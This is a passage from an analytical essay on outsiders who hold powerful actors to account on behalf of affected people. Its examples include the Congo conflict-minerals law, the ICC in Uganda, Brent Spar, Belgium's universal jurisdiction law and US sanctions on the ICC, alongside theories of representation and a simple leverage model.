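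Although the law did not ban Congolese minerals or penalize their use, companies feared the publicity. Congo supplied only a tiny part of the world's tin, tungsten and gold and about 15 per cent of its coltan, the ore of tantalum, so many companies found it easier to buy elsewhere than to trace their supply chains back to mines in a war zone. In 2011, two industry coalitions whose members included Apple, Dell, HP and Nokia announced that they would stop buying from smelters that could not show their minerals were conflict-free. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin then stopped buying there.

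Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, had meanwhile banned all mining by hand in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban was officially meant to deal with conflict minerals, but some scholars suspect the government mainly wanted to clear unlicensed miners off land it had promised to industrial companies. If so, the campaign gave the miners' own government an excuse to act against them.

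### What happened to the Congolese

In the first statistical study, which covered the period to 2012, the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that the law increased looting and shifted battles from the tin, tantalum and tungsten areas to the gold areas. They explained this with the idea of a "stationary bandit", an armed group that controls a mine and taxes it regularly, and so has some interest in keeping the miners alive and working. When the mine stops earning money, the group may loot civilians instead or fight for a gold mine, since gold is much easier to smuggle.

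Stoop and colleagues extended the analysis to 2015 and used a map of 2,282 mining sites, up from 659 in the earlier study. Across 70 territories in eastern Congo, they compared changes in violence in areas covered by the policy with changes elsewhere, controlling for mineral prices and rainfall. For a territory with the average number of gold mines, they estimated that the frequency of battles rose by 44 per cent from its level before the law, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent.

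These are relative increases in fairly rare events. In the average month between 2004 and 2015, 11 per cent of the territories had a battle and 4 per cent had looting. The increases still matter because the campaigners had promised that violence would fall. In *More Legislation, More Violence?*, a shorter version of their study, Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt cautioned that looting per person may not have decreased in the tin, tantalum and tungsten areas.

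Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, studied deaths among infants born before 2013 and estimated that the boycott raised the probability of infant death in villages near the targeted mines by at least 143 per cent. They also found suggestive evidence that mothers had used less health care for their babies, as one would expect if families had lost their income. An estimate this large calls for some caution, especially since Kabila's ban came only weeks after the law and their effects are hard to separate. But even a much smaller effect would be a terrible result for a law meant to protect these communities.

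### The defenders' reply

Supporters of Section 1502 accepted that miners had suffered but thought this was necessary to weaken the armed groups. Two years after the law passed, advocacy groups claimed that it had helped to cut the armed groups' profits from tin, tantalum and tungsten by 65 per cent. Supporters expected the armed groups to eventually run short of weapons and recruits, allowing the state to move in and the local economy to recover. Companies could also set up closed supply chains through which miners could sell legally.

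Stoop and colleagues thought this unlikely because the state was itself predatory and the disputes over land and power remained. In 2024 Baik and colleagues tested it with more years of data, up to 2019. They found that violence rose in gold areas but fell in areas with the other three minerals. This is probably the defenders' best evidence, since it suggests the law worked where the minerals were traceable.

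Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) disputed that result in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*. They pointed out that Baik and colleagues treated 2014, when reporting began, as the start of the policy, although companies and the Congolese government had begun reacting in 2010. Because its data covered 2010 to 2019, the earlier study compared two periods that both came after the law. Some of the apparent increase in violence may also have been better reporting, since a local monitoring project founded in 2017 was the only source for 6 per cent of reported violent events in eastern Congo that year and 38 per cent the next.

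Rockmore and colleagues, who work for the US government but wrote in their own names, compared territories from 2004 to 2022. They mainly measured whether any violence occurred in a given month, which depends less on how thoroughly people record each event. They found no reduction in violence. The law had spread conflict across gold-mining territories and had no measurable effect in those with the other three minerals. The law may also have displaced violence into the comparison territories, in which case the estimates are too low.

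On this evidence, the long-run benefit claimed by the law's defenders had not appeared after 12 years. Some miners may still be better off because armed men left their mine, and averages across a territory would miss that. The law's supporters can fairly reply that they asked for tracing and companies chose to leave, but companies had an obvious reason to leave, and critics said so before the SEC finished its rule.

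The campaigners did not want miners to lose their livelihoods and had little to gain from it. But they overestimated how much of the conflict minerals explained. They also failed to track the miners' immediate interest, which was to sell what they dug without armed men taking a share. A story about blood-stained phones was more useful for persuading consumers and Congress. Americans had to judge whether the remedy was acceptable, and most of the harm from their misjudgment fell on the Congolese.

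### Answering to consumers or to workers

Private labour-standards schemes, which set rules for factories and farms and check whether they comply, offer evidence on whether it matters who holds an organisation to account. In their work on proxy accountability, Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald found that schemes answerable to consumers and activists made different choices from schemes answerable to workers. The schemes also differed in other ways, including their histories and the industries they covered, so the comparison cannot prove that accountability alone caused the difference.

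The explanation is still plausible. Consumers want to avoid feeling complicit in something shocking, and may care most about the abuses that are easiest to picture. Workers have to consider how a rule will affect their pay and jobs. For example, a shopper may see a strict limit on overtime as progress, while a worker whose basic wage does not cover the rent may see it as a pay cut.

Child labour in Bangladesh is a well-known example of the gap. In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban American imports made by children. It never became law, but the threat led garment factories to dismiss an estimated 50,000 children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in *The State of the World's Children 1997* that follow-up visits found some of them crushing stones, hustling on the street or working in prostitution. In 1995 the manufacturers, UNICEF and the International Labour Organization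 agreed on a better approach, which was to move children from the factories into school and give them a small monthly payment.

Like the refugee who refused to name the aid worker, the Bangladeshi children and their families needed something to live on after a surrogate had acted. They presumably did not want factory work for its own sake.

### Victims and prosecutors in northern Uganda

Researchers can also ask victims directly. From the late 1980s the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel force led by Joseph Kony, killed and abducted civilians in northern Uganda. The government moved much of the population into squalid camps, and its soldiers also committed abuses. In spring 2005, leaders of the Acholi, the people who had suffered most, travelled to The Hague to warn the International Criminal Court (ICC) that prosecutions could endanger peace talks. Later that year the ICC issued arrest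 warrants for Kony and four of his commanders.

Phuong Pham, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 2,585 adults in four northern districts in 2005 for *Forgotten Voices*, and 2,875 in eight districts two years later for *When the War Ends*. In the second survey, people most often named health care (45 per cent) and peace (44 per cent) among their priorities. Only 3 per cent named justice, so the prosecutors appeared to be working on something that very few respondents had named as a priority.

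But the same people also cared about justice. In 2007, 70 per cent thought it important to hold those responsible for the abuses accountable. In 2005, 66 per cent had favoured punishing the LRA, and 65 per cent had supported the government's amnesty for its members. Only 4 per cent thought that amnesty should be unconditional, and most wanted the rebels to confess, apologise or give something back, so these answers conflict less than they might seem to.

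The ICC's prosecutors cannot build clinics, so their failure to provide what people wanted most is a minor criticism. A more serious one is that the warrants may have hindered peace. Kony demanded that the court withdraw them and never signed the agreement that negotiators had prepared by 2008. Others argue that the warrants helped bring the LRA to the talks, and nobody can say with confidence whether Kony would have signed without them.

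The prosecutors could have taken such worries into account, because the court's statute allows them to halt a case that would not serve "the interests of justice", considering the interests of victims. In a 2007 policy paper, the prosecutor's office distinguished the interests of justice from the interests of peace and left peace to other institutions. This division of labour is reasonable for a court, but it meant that the victims' wish for peace had little weight in the decisions the court made on their behalf.

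The ICC also prosecuted selectively, charging only LRA commanders although its prosecutors could investigate Ugandan soldiers too. Uganda's government had referred the situation to the court, and investigators needed the government's help to work in the country. The court therefore acted as a surrogate for people harmed by the LRA but not for those harmed by the army.

### Better than nobody?

One could reply that it is unreasonable to expect this much of surrogates. People with no vote, no money and no effective government cannot choose between a good surrogate and a mediocre one, and an NGO that neglects Burundi to write about Turkey has at least helped some Turks. Rubenstein herself defended surrogate accountability as a second-best option.

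The reply is strong when the failure lies in which cases a surrogate selects. Burundians are usually no worse off for Amnesty's work on Turkey than they would be if Amnesty did not exist. They lose out only if that work draws away attention or money they would otherwise have received. Ron and colleagues worry that this may happen, with heavy reporting on powerful countries pushing abuses in small and poor ones further to the margins. But the effect can also go the other way, as it did when the manager raised money on famous cases and spent some of it elsewhere.

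It is much weaker when the surrogate makes the wrong demands. A surrogate that imposes the wrong sanction can leave people worse off than if nobody had acted, and the studies of Section 1502 suggest that this happened to many Congolese. The danger also grows with the surrogate's power. An NGO that misjudges what people want does little damage if everyone ignores its report, but it can put people across a region out of work if it persuades Congress.

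A second reply is that affected people disagree, so no surrogate could track them all. Congolese opinion on Section 1502 was divided. Nicolas Djomo, the Catholic bishop who led Congo's bishops' conference, urged American legislators in 2012 to support a strong rule. In 2017, after a draft order by President Donald Trump to suspend the law leaked, Congo's mining minister warned that suspension would encourage armed groups. A miner who had lost his income and a woman driven from her village by militiamen could reasonably want different things. So could residents of tin areas and gold areas, if the law moved the fighting from one to the other.

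Disagreement makes tracking harder, but some choices are still better than others. A bishop and a minister do not stand to lose their income when the mines close, so their support is no substitute for asking the miners. The minister's government also had its own interest in who controlled the mines. A surrogate can often find out roughly how opinion is divided. Researchers managed to interview almost 3,000 people in northern Uganda, where many still lived in camps, so campaigners with several years to prepare a law could have commissioned a similar survey in eastern Congo.

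When affected people disagree, surrogates can more easily defend a demand that most of them share, or that does little harm to those who object, than one that helps some and harms others. In Uganda, people who disagreed about trials mostly agreed that the rebels should acknowledge what they had done. In Congo, miners and displaced villagers both wanted armed men to leave the mines.

### Signs of good tracking

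An observer has to judge how well a surrogate tracks people's interests by its behaviour. A request from the affected people before the campaign begins is good initial evidence. The Tibetan campaigners had signed letters from residents of the area, and the Ghanaian NGOs that lobbied the International Monetary Fund had first held public forums. Such a request is weaker evidence if the surrogate solicited it after choosing its cause, or if it came from a local partner that depends on the surrogate's money.

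Consultation should also have affected what the NGO did. If an NGO says it listened, one can ask what it dropped or added as a result. The Chentex campaigners decided not to call for a boycott, although a boycott would have been simpler to explain to shoppers. That decision is better evidence of consultation than a photograph of activists and workers together.

How a surrogate treats the people its sanction will hurt is especially good evidence of whose interests it tracks. Before it acts, a surrogate that tracks people's interests will try to find out who could lose work, aid or safety, and will arrange some protection for them. In Bangladesh, the schools and monthly payments came only after thousands of children had lost their jobs. Section 1502 contained no comparable support for miners.

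An observer can compare a surrogate's list of cases with independent measures of harm, as Ron and colleagues did with Amnesty's. Some mismatch is inevitable, because a small case may set a useful precedent and some places are too dangerous to visit. But the surrogate should be able to explain the gaps with reasons it would be willing to give the people it left out. Ending its work in a country when television coverage stops but the abuses continue is a bad sign.

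The terms a surrogate accepts show which demands it was willing to give up. The Chentex settlement apparently did nothing for most of the dismissed workers, and Microsoft offered nothing to the Palestinians under surveillance. Neither outcome proves bad faith, since the campaigners and journalists may have got all they could. We would want to know whether they asked for more, and whether they told the people affected what they had failed to win.

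Finally, a surrogate has to measure what the affected people would have measured. The supporters of Section 1502 counted the armed groups' lost profits, while a mining family would have looked at whether it could sell its ore, pay for a clinic and sleep at home. Congress did order its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to assess regularly whether the law promoted peace and security in Congo. In 2024 the office reported finding no evidence that the law had reduced violence.

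## What entitles a surrogate to act, and who can correct it

A surrogate may have no authority from the affected people, even if it chooses its cases fairly and asks for what they want. In 2000 *The Economist* raised this objection about Oxfam, the international aid and advocacy organisation, by asking "Who elected Oxfam?"

The power-wielder can ask what right an outsider has to judge it, and the affected people can ask who told the surrogate to act for them. An answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. For example, The Gambia could point to a treaty that Myanmar had joined, but the Rohingya had not chosen The Gambia to represent them. Political theorists have written mostly about the affected people's question.

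### Representation without elections

One answer is that people can represent others without winning an election. Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as a claim, made to an audience, that a person or organisation stands for some group. Members of parliament, campaigners and celebrities all make such claims. For Saward, a claim's legitimacy depends mainly on whether the people it concerns accept it. An NGO that tells Congress what Yemeni families want is making a representative claim, which the families could endorse or reject.

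Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, asked what could replace the vote for representatives nobody elected. One of her examples is the musician Bono, who said that he represented many Africans with no voice and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." People like him claim to represent others first, and any approval comes later. Supporters can show approval by joining an organisation, buying a book or agreeing in public debate. They can show disapproval by leaving or by criticising the representative. Peers can also damage the representative's reputation.

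Montanaro starts from the principle that people should influence a decision in proportion to their stake in it. National elections violate this principle when a decision harms foreigners. A self-authorised representative can instead claim to represent everyone the decision affects, wherever they live, and its claim may help scattered people discover that they share a grievance. We can judge whether such a representative is democratic by asking whether the affected people can authorise it and hold it to account.

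Often the people a surrogate acts for can do neither. Most of the informal methods on Montanaro's list are available only to the surrogate's supporters. A member in Dublin can cancel her subscription, but a villager in Khashamir has none and may never learn that anyone spoke for him. The test is therefore hardest to pass where people most need a surrogate. One could ask instead whether the villager would accept the claim if he heard it, but someone else would have to guess his answer.

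The test is still useful where affected people have their own organisation. The Zapatistas could publicly disown an NGO that misrepresented them, so an NGO that kept their support had some authorisation.

### Judging surrogates by their use of power

Rubenstein gives three reasons for not making good representation the main standard for advocacy NGOs. One is that people cannot agree on when an NGO is representing anyone. If it represents people only when it says so, it can escape the standard by denying that it represents them, as most NGOs do. In a survey she cites, fewer than 10 per cent claimed to speak for the global South or its NGOs. If it represents people whenever its audience thinks so, it has no say in how others judge it. It might instead represent people whenever it makes claims about their interests, but the same report can count as representation, expert evidence or simply a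 contribution to public debate.

Her next reason is that much advocacy is not representation. An NGO may give a local group information or press an elected government to keep its promises. Finally, even an NGO that does represent people is often a worse representative than their own organisations. It usually knows less about local conditions, and the people it represents cannot punish it. A member of parliament should represent her voters as well as she can, whereas an NGO may do better to step back and support somebody else.

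Many NGOs prefer to call themselves "partners" of the people they help. Rubenstein finds this inadequate too, because one partner still depends on the other for money, even when both are treated as equals in meetings. Under its partnership policy, Oxfam Canada aims to make Oxfam redundant. Rubenstein approves of this aim but thinks an arrangement designed to end one side's involvement is no longer a partnership in the ordinary sense.

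She proposes to judge advocacy NGOs by how they use power. An NGO that shapes the policies of coercive institutions, directly or through public opinion, has what she calls "quasi-governmental" power. She assumes that this power brings duties, whatever the NGO calls itself. She describes four ways of misusing it and matches each with a principle.

| Misuse of power | Principle |
|---|---|
| Significantly undermining the basic interests of poor and marginalised people | Do not do this to any individual, and make sure the expected benefits to such groups outweigh the harms |
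| Displacing these people or their more legitimate representatives | Minimise displacement |
| Cultivating or keeping the capacity for arbitrary interference | Minimise this capacity |
| "Low-balling": exploiting injustice to offer terms that a weaker group would refuse in fairer conditions | Be wary of making such offers |

Arbitrary interference means affecting people significantly without any pressure to consider their interests and preferences. An NGO can misuse power in this way without doing anything, because others may defer to it as a precaution. Eric Kajemba, the Congolese civil society leader who had criticised the conflict minerals campaign, said his colleagues were unhappy with Global Witness and ENOUGH but ready to work with such influential groups.

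Rubenstein contrasts that campaign with one in Ghana. In March 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs published a report arguing that national health insurance might cover as little as 18 per cent of the population, although official figures implied 62 per cent. The insurance authority accused Oxfam of trying to tarnish an African initiative, but it later changed its method and produced a much lower figure.

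Rubenstein judges Oxfam fairly favorably. It had little capacity for arbitrary interference, because Ghana is a stable democracy where officials and local NGOs could dispute Oxfam's claims. But the insurance authority and the World Bank both kept referring to "the Oxfam report", which pushed the Ghanaian NGOs into the background of their own campaign. Oxfam did not intend this, but in Rubenstein's view displacement can be unintentional.

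It is less clear whether Oxfam had offered its partners unfairly poor terms. Oxfam helped to fund the report, and the Ghanaian NGOs might have insisted on different terms if they could have paid for it themselves. An Oxfam official told Rubenstein that the organisations had worked as equals, and an official from one of the Ghanaian NGOs partly agreed.

This approach suits surrogates well because it also covers those that claim to represent nobody, such as newspapers. But a surrogate can avoid misuse and still have no right to act, just as someone who takes over a neighbour's lawsuit without asking has no right to run it, however well they do so. Rubenstein could reply that an NGO needs no special permission to publish a report, since anyone may do that. This is convincing for publishing, but less so for drafting a law or negotiating a settlement, where the surrogate's choices bind other people.

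Her principles also leave difficult trade-offs unresolved. She accepts that severe displacement could be worse than a modest harm to someone's interests, and that an NGO may sometimes be justified in misusing its power to prevent a much greater abuse. But she warns that this reasoning is dangerous, because an NGO that silences its critics for the sake of the cause may be silencing the people who know its plan will fail.

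### A right to refuse

Dovi is less willing than Rubenstein to let surrogates decide when people need them. She wants people to be able to veto, limit or delay the help that aid organisations give them, which she calls "accountability as resistance". She also wants them to have a choice of surrogates. She reasons that accepting help means little if one cannot refuse it, and she expects refusals to push organisations to offer something better.

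The case of the refugee who would not name the aid worker illustrates Dovi's point. Dovi suggests that an organisation whose aid workers exploited women should have to guarantee those women food. The women could then refuse the men without letting their children go hungry.

Dovi's proposals draw on a 1999 review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. They found that people who have committed to a decision tend to justify it rather than criticise it, so Dovi wants opportunities for refusal at the planning stage. She wants organisations to have complaints procedures and to show how complaints changed their plans. They should also consult people other than their usual partners, because people examine their own reasoning more critically when they do not know what an audience thinks.

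Dovi admits that the wrong people could capture a veto, that the corrupt could profit from it and that it could delay urgent help. Surrogate accountability adds a further danger, because the power-wielder wants the victims to refuse. The Chentex factory's managers paid for the buses that took workers to a demonstration against the campaign. A state that had bombed a village could likewise bribe or frighten a few families into asking an NGO to drop the case.

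People scattered across a war zone probably could not use a right of refusal collectively, because they cannot meet, many cannot communicate safely, and some have fled abroad. At the information stage, however, each person can refuse individually, as witnesses in the Myanmar case could when UN investigators wanted to share their statements. A witness who refused could protect herself without preventing anyone else from testifying.

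Individual vetoes would not work for sanctions, because a ban on fuel sales to an army affects everyone in the war zone, and no single person should be able to block it for everyone else. A surrogate would instead have to consult organisations that survivors had already formed. *Accountability from Below* (Hunt and Kapilashrami, 2025) describes one such organisation in Tigray, a region of Ethiopia where war ruined the health system. The Tigray Medical Association became a rights-based coalition and set up a working group on transitional justice with women's associations, legal advocates and other civil society groups.

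A foreign surrogate could show such a group its planned demands, suspend any that the group rejected and ask again after a few months. This would give each survivor much less control than an individual veto, since doctors and lawyers may want different things from farmers in a camp. It would work only for decisions that the surrogate can postpone or reverse. A newspaper cannot take back a name it has published, so the person named has to be able to refuse beforehand.

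### Who holds the surrogate to account?

If a powerful state needs a surrogate to oversee it, the surrogate seems to need an overseer too, and so does that overseer. Adding overseers only makes this regress longer. It can stop if the last overseer answers to the affected people, or if several overseers check one another so that none has the final word, and existing arrangements do some of both.

Donors have the most direct control over NGOs. Grant and Keohane observe that few NGOs have well-defined procedures for answering to anyone except their members and financial contributors. A donor can stop funding an NGO that wastes money or embarrasses itself, but may never find out that a successful campaign hurt the people it was meant to help.

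Other NGOs can refuse to cooperate with one that supplies bad information. Refusal works better against factual errors than against assumptions the whole sector shares. NGOs have also written codes of conduct. Dovi cites a count of at least 309 self-regulation initiatives worldwide since the 1990s, but she notes that a prominent one, the INGO Accountability Charter, relied on reporting and had no complaints procedure.

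Courts can punish fraud and award damages for false statements, which mainly protects donors and the targets of campaigns. A foreign villager whose surrogate asked for the wrong remedy would rarely have a legal claim against the surrogate. Rival surrogates can expose a mistake and offer to take over the case. Dovi hopes that such competition will give people more choice, but it does so only if they can switch surrogates. She acknowledges that NGOs may also avoid communities that have learned to punish them.

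Complaints procedures let affected people object directly, but those people do not always use them. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024), a book chapter on who should influence NGOs' decisions, notes that some procedures require literacy in places where few people can read. It recommends that powerful outsiders also answer to activist groups that are themselves accountable to the people affected, an arrangement it calls "accountability to the accountable". One of its examples is Thousand Currents, an American organisation that gives grassroots groups long-term, unconditional grants and asks those groups to evaluate it.

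This could end the regress by tracing accountability back to the affected people, but it requires groups that are accountable to them, and a surrogate may struggle to identify such groups. Groups that depend on a funder also have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

Grant and Keohane are somewhat reassured by the weakness of NGOs, which have no army and need a good reputation. But they concede that these constraints loosen as an NGO grows stronger, which is when its mistakes do the most damage.

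### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

A mistake by the environmental group Greenpeace in 1995 shows how correction can work. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in deep water off north-west Britain. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, and many Germans boycotted Shell's petrol stations. On 16 June, Greenpeace claimed that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board, according to Hacke (2023), writing for a University of Sheffield history site. Four days later, Shell agreed to dispose of the buoy on land, according to DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005).

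Greenpeace's figure was badly wrong. The Independent reported that Greenpeace activists had lowered containers through vent pipes to sample the tanks, and had probably collected oil trapped in the pipes instead. The error emerged after correspondence with Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company that Shell had hired to survey the buoy. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995) reports that Greenpeace admitted the mistake in a September letter to the chairman of Shell UK, but still insisted that sinking the buoy would have been wrong.

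*DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1995) reported that the inspectors estimated 75 to 100 tonnes of oil remained, while Shell had estimated 53. Shell's figure was too low, but Greenpeace's was at least 55 times the inspectors' estimate.

Grant and Keohane call the inspectors' verdict a good example of peer accountability. The label is a little odd for a company working for Shell, but Greenpeace's reputation did suffer. The Independent's editorial *Better to blunder than to lie* warned that supporters would soon desert Greenpeace if it had the failings they disliked in governments and businesses. Hacke writes that Greenpeace lost the trust of supporters and the media, especially in Britain.

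Greenpeace corrected its false figure and apologized 11 weeks after Shell had given in, and Shell did not go back to its original plan. The figure was probably not decisive, since the campaign had been running for weeks when Greenpeace published it. If it had been decisive, the apology would have come too late to help Shell.

Shell could also defend itself, because it had its own figures, access to the buoy and the money to hire inspectors. Other people harmed by a surrogate's mistakes seldom have any of these. The Congolese miners who lost their income after the conflict minerals campaign had to wait for academics to measure the damage. We should therefore expect surrogates to correct errors that hurt a rich opponent sooner than errors that hurt the people they act for.

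### States and courts

Governments and courts have formal authority, but it usually comes from someone other than the victims. Montanaro discusses Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as representing gay and lesbian people throughout the United States. His constituents knew about this work and could vote him out if they disliked it, but a gay voter in Texas could not.

A third state that takes up the cause of foreign victims is in a similar position, because only its own citizens can vote out its government. Palestinians have no such power over the South African government that sued Israel. An election may entitle a government to spend its citizens' money and goodwill on a case, but it does not show that the victims want the case or the remedies it seeks.

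A surrogate can better justify its actions to a power-wielder that has consented by treaty to being held to account. By joining the Genocide Convention, Myanmar agreed in advance that other members could sue it. NGOs rarely have such consent from the states they criticise, although the World Bank gave something similar to affected people and their agents when it set up the Inspection Panel.

A right of refusal suits courts less well than NGOs. Grant and Keohane point out that judges have a duty to resist the people who appointed them if obeying would mean bending the law. Judges must have the same duty to resist victims, because a judge who convicted or acquitted on victims' instructions would deny the accused a fair trial.

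Victims can still have a say before and after the verdict. They can influence whether someone brings the case, whether their own testimony becomes evidence and what compensation to claim. The Gambia, for example, could ask Rohingya organisations what they want before the court decides how much Myanmar must pay.

Rubenstein's standard is the easiest to extend to governments, because they have the kind of power that advocacy NGOs have only in part. She suspects that some of her arguments apply beyond NGOs. A government that cuts off trade can harm far more people than an NGO that publishes a misleading report, so it has a stronger duty to find out who will suffer. But the voters who could punish it for getting this wrong live at home and may not notice the damage.

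### Judging the Tibet campaign

The three approaches lead to different conclusions about the International Campaign for Tibet, which acted for residents of the area where the World Bank's Qinghai project was to resettle poor farmers.

The campaign does well on the representation test for the residents who had signed letters, because they had authorised it and could in principle withdraw. It had no such authority from the thousands of other residents. The test does not cover its treatment of the farmers, because the campaign never claimed to represent them.

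Rubenstein's standard applies to the farmers because the campaign helped to stop their move. Whether this undermined their basic interests depends on whether losing a promised improvement counts as a harm. If it does, and the loss was serious, the campaign broke her first principle even if the residents gained more than the farmers lost. The charge of displacement is weaker, because the Inspection Panel limits foreign representatives.

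The campaign does badly on Dovi's test with almost everyone. Secrecy left even the signatories little chance to object to what it did for them, and the farmers had no way to refuse its intervention. The Chinese government caused much of this by making open contact with a foreign NGO dangerous, and the campaign could not simply have organised a vote in Qinghai.

The campaign could have satisfied the representation test by collecting more signatures. To meet Rubenstein's standard, it would also have had to press the Bank to help the farmers in some other way, such as by funding improvements to the land they already worked. Dovi would have wanted the campaign to look for farmers and residents who disagreed with it before settling on its demands. It might have found some among people who had recently left the region, though they could not have spoken for everyone who stayed.

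## When a surrogate has leverage, and how dominant states retaliate

A surrogate with a good claim to act may still fail. It needs leverage, the ability to impose a loss large and likely enough to change the power-wielder's conduct. It also has to expect the power-wielder to retaliate, and decide whether it can withstand the harm.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real dispute.

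Suppose a state has a policy worth G to it. If it keeps the policy, there is a chance p that a surrogate, or somebody the surrogate has recruited, will impose a sanction that causes it a loss of L. The state gives up the policy when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than G. If G is 10, p is 0.3 and L is 40, the expected loss is 12, so the state gives up the policy. If p fell to 0.25, the expected loss would be 10, the same as G, and the state would have no reason to change.

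A surrogate expects a benefit B from acting, such as progress for its cause. Acting uses C in staff, money and time, and there is a chance q that the state will retaliate and do the surrogate harm R. The surrogate acts when B is greater than C + q × R. If B is 6, C is 2, q is 0.5 and R is 4, the sum is 4, so the surrogate acts. If R rises to 12 and nothing else changes, the sum is 8 and the surrogate stays out.

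If every surrogate stays out, p falls to zero and the state can keep its policy, however large L would have been. A state can therefore protect a policy either by making itself less vulnerable to sanctions or by raising R until nobody tries to impose them. Raising R may require fewer resources, since the state never has to carry out a threat that works.

Surrogates can respond by acting together. If five of them split the retaliation of 12, each faces a total expected loss of 3.2, so all five act. Even two would be enough, since each would face an expected loss of 5.

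These results depend on several assumptions. Both sides know the numbers and care only about average gains and losses. The state believes that giving up the policy will end the threat of a sanction. Each of the five surrogates incurs the full C, and gets the full B only if it acts. The state loses nothing by retaliating, but the total harm it can do stays at 12 however many surrogates there are.

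The assumption about total harm matters most for joint action. If the state can do harm of 12 to each of the five surrogates, each again faces a loss of 8 and none acts. Free-riding can also break up the group, because a surrogate that would gain 6 even without acting has good reason to leave the risk to the others.

The model also treats the surrogate as one actor that both decides and bears the consequences. In practice, a country's judges may open a case while its government suffers the retaliation, and the government may then stop the judges. B includes only the surrogate's own benefit, so the affected outsiders may want the surrogate to act when R is too high, or wish it had stayed out when R is low, as many Congolese miners probably did.

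### Where leverage comes from

A surrogate has a lot of leverage when a state needs something that the surrogate can withhold and nobody else will supply. Unit 8200 apparently lost little when Microsoft cut it off, because it could move its recordings to another cloud. European judges had more leverage over American surveillance because American companies could not easily replace their European users.

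Grant and Keohane argue that democracies with many ties to other countries are easier to restrain than financially self-sufficient autocracies. Such democracies need cooperation and try not to differ from their peers. But the more powerful a state is, the less any one negotiation may constrain it.

Even a very large L may not be enough. The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves was both large and certain, but Russia went on fighting. It may have valued the war more than the money. It may also have doubted that ending the war would get the money back, which would violate the model's assumption that a state can escape the sanction by giving way.

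### Belgium's universal jurisdiction law

In 1993 Belgium's parliament passed a law that let Belgian courts try war crimes committed anywhere, and in 1999 it added genocide and crimes against humanity. Victims could file complaints themselves, so people whose cases courts at home would not hear began to turn to Belgium. The law led to the trial of four Rwandans for their part in the 1994 genocide and to dozens of complaints against foreign leaders (Human Rights Watch, 2003).

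Some of these leaders came from much stronger states. One complaint was against Ariel Sharon, Israel's prime minister, over the 1982 massacres of Palestinian refugees at Sabra and Shatila in Beirut, which took place while he was defence minister. Others were against former President George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf over the 1991 Gulf War. A mostly Iraqi group then accused General Tommy Franks, who had led the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

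That March, Powell, by then secretary of state, complained that such laws put officials at "easy risk" when they travel (quoted in Ratner 2003, *Belgium's War Crimes Statute*). In April the Belgian parliament added filters to prevent abuse of the law, but this did not satisfy the US government.

In Brussels on 12 June, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, threatened that the United States would oppose any more spending on NATO's new headquarters in the city until Belgium resolved the matter (Garamone 2003, *Rumsfeld calls Belgium suits 'absurd'*). American officials might also stop coming to meetings there. Rumsfeld objected that Belgium had made its legal system a platform for "divisive, politicized lawsuits" against officials of its allies. The new building was to cost €400 million, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum.

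Parliament repealed the law on 1 August. From then on, Belgian courts could try such crimes only if the suspect was Belgian or lived in Belgium, if the victim was Belgian or had lived there for at least three years, or if a treaty required it. Human Rights Watch's *Belgium* (2003) adds that victims lost most of their direct access to the courts. A state prosecutor would decide whether to proceed unless the suspect was Belgian or lived in Belgium.

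The Belgian prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, denied that he was giving in to American pressure and blamed people who used the law for their own political ends, RFE/RL reported. His account has some support. Parliament added filters to the law in April, before Rumsfeld's threat, and the foreign minister, Louis Michel, called the complaint against Franks an abuse of the law, according to European Sources Online. The Belgian legal scholar Pierre d'Argent objected that independent judges were making foreign policy, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Belgium makes justice less global*. But parliament chose to keep the law in April and had repealed it by August, and Rumsfeld's threat is the most likely explanation for that change.

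B was small for the Belgian government because most complainants were foreigners who could not vote in Belgium, while R included the possible loss of NATO's headquarters. Unlike the complainants and judges, the government had to weigh that loss, and it had the votes to change the law. It also apparently had no one to share the risk with. The Electronic Intifada's *2003*, a strongly partisan account, claims that Belgium asked its EU partners for support and received none.

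Despite the repeal, Parliament preserved several cases that were already under way, including those on the Rwandan genocide, the killing of two Belgian priests in Guatemala, and Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. Belgium later took Senegal, where Habré lived, to the ICJ for failing to try or extradite him, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. None of these cases upset a state that could threaten Belgium. Belgium has since become a relatively minor player in universal jurisdiction, according to *Belgian Waffling on Universal Jurisdiction*.

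### American sanctions since 2025

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is harder to threaten than Belgium because it has 125 member states. It can try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. Palestine is a member, and in November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

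Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declared a national emergency over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of American allies, without their governments' consent. The order lets the US government sanction people and organisations that help with such prosecutions. The sanctions spread from the chief prosecutor to the whole court in 20 months. In the same period, the State Department used visa bans against another group of foreigners.

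| Date | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor | Sanctions |
| June 2025 | Four ICC judges | Sanctions |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories | Sanctions |
| August 2025 | Two ICC judges and two deputy prosecutors | Sanctions |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights organisations | Sanctions |
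| 18 December 2025 | Two ICC judges | Sanctions |
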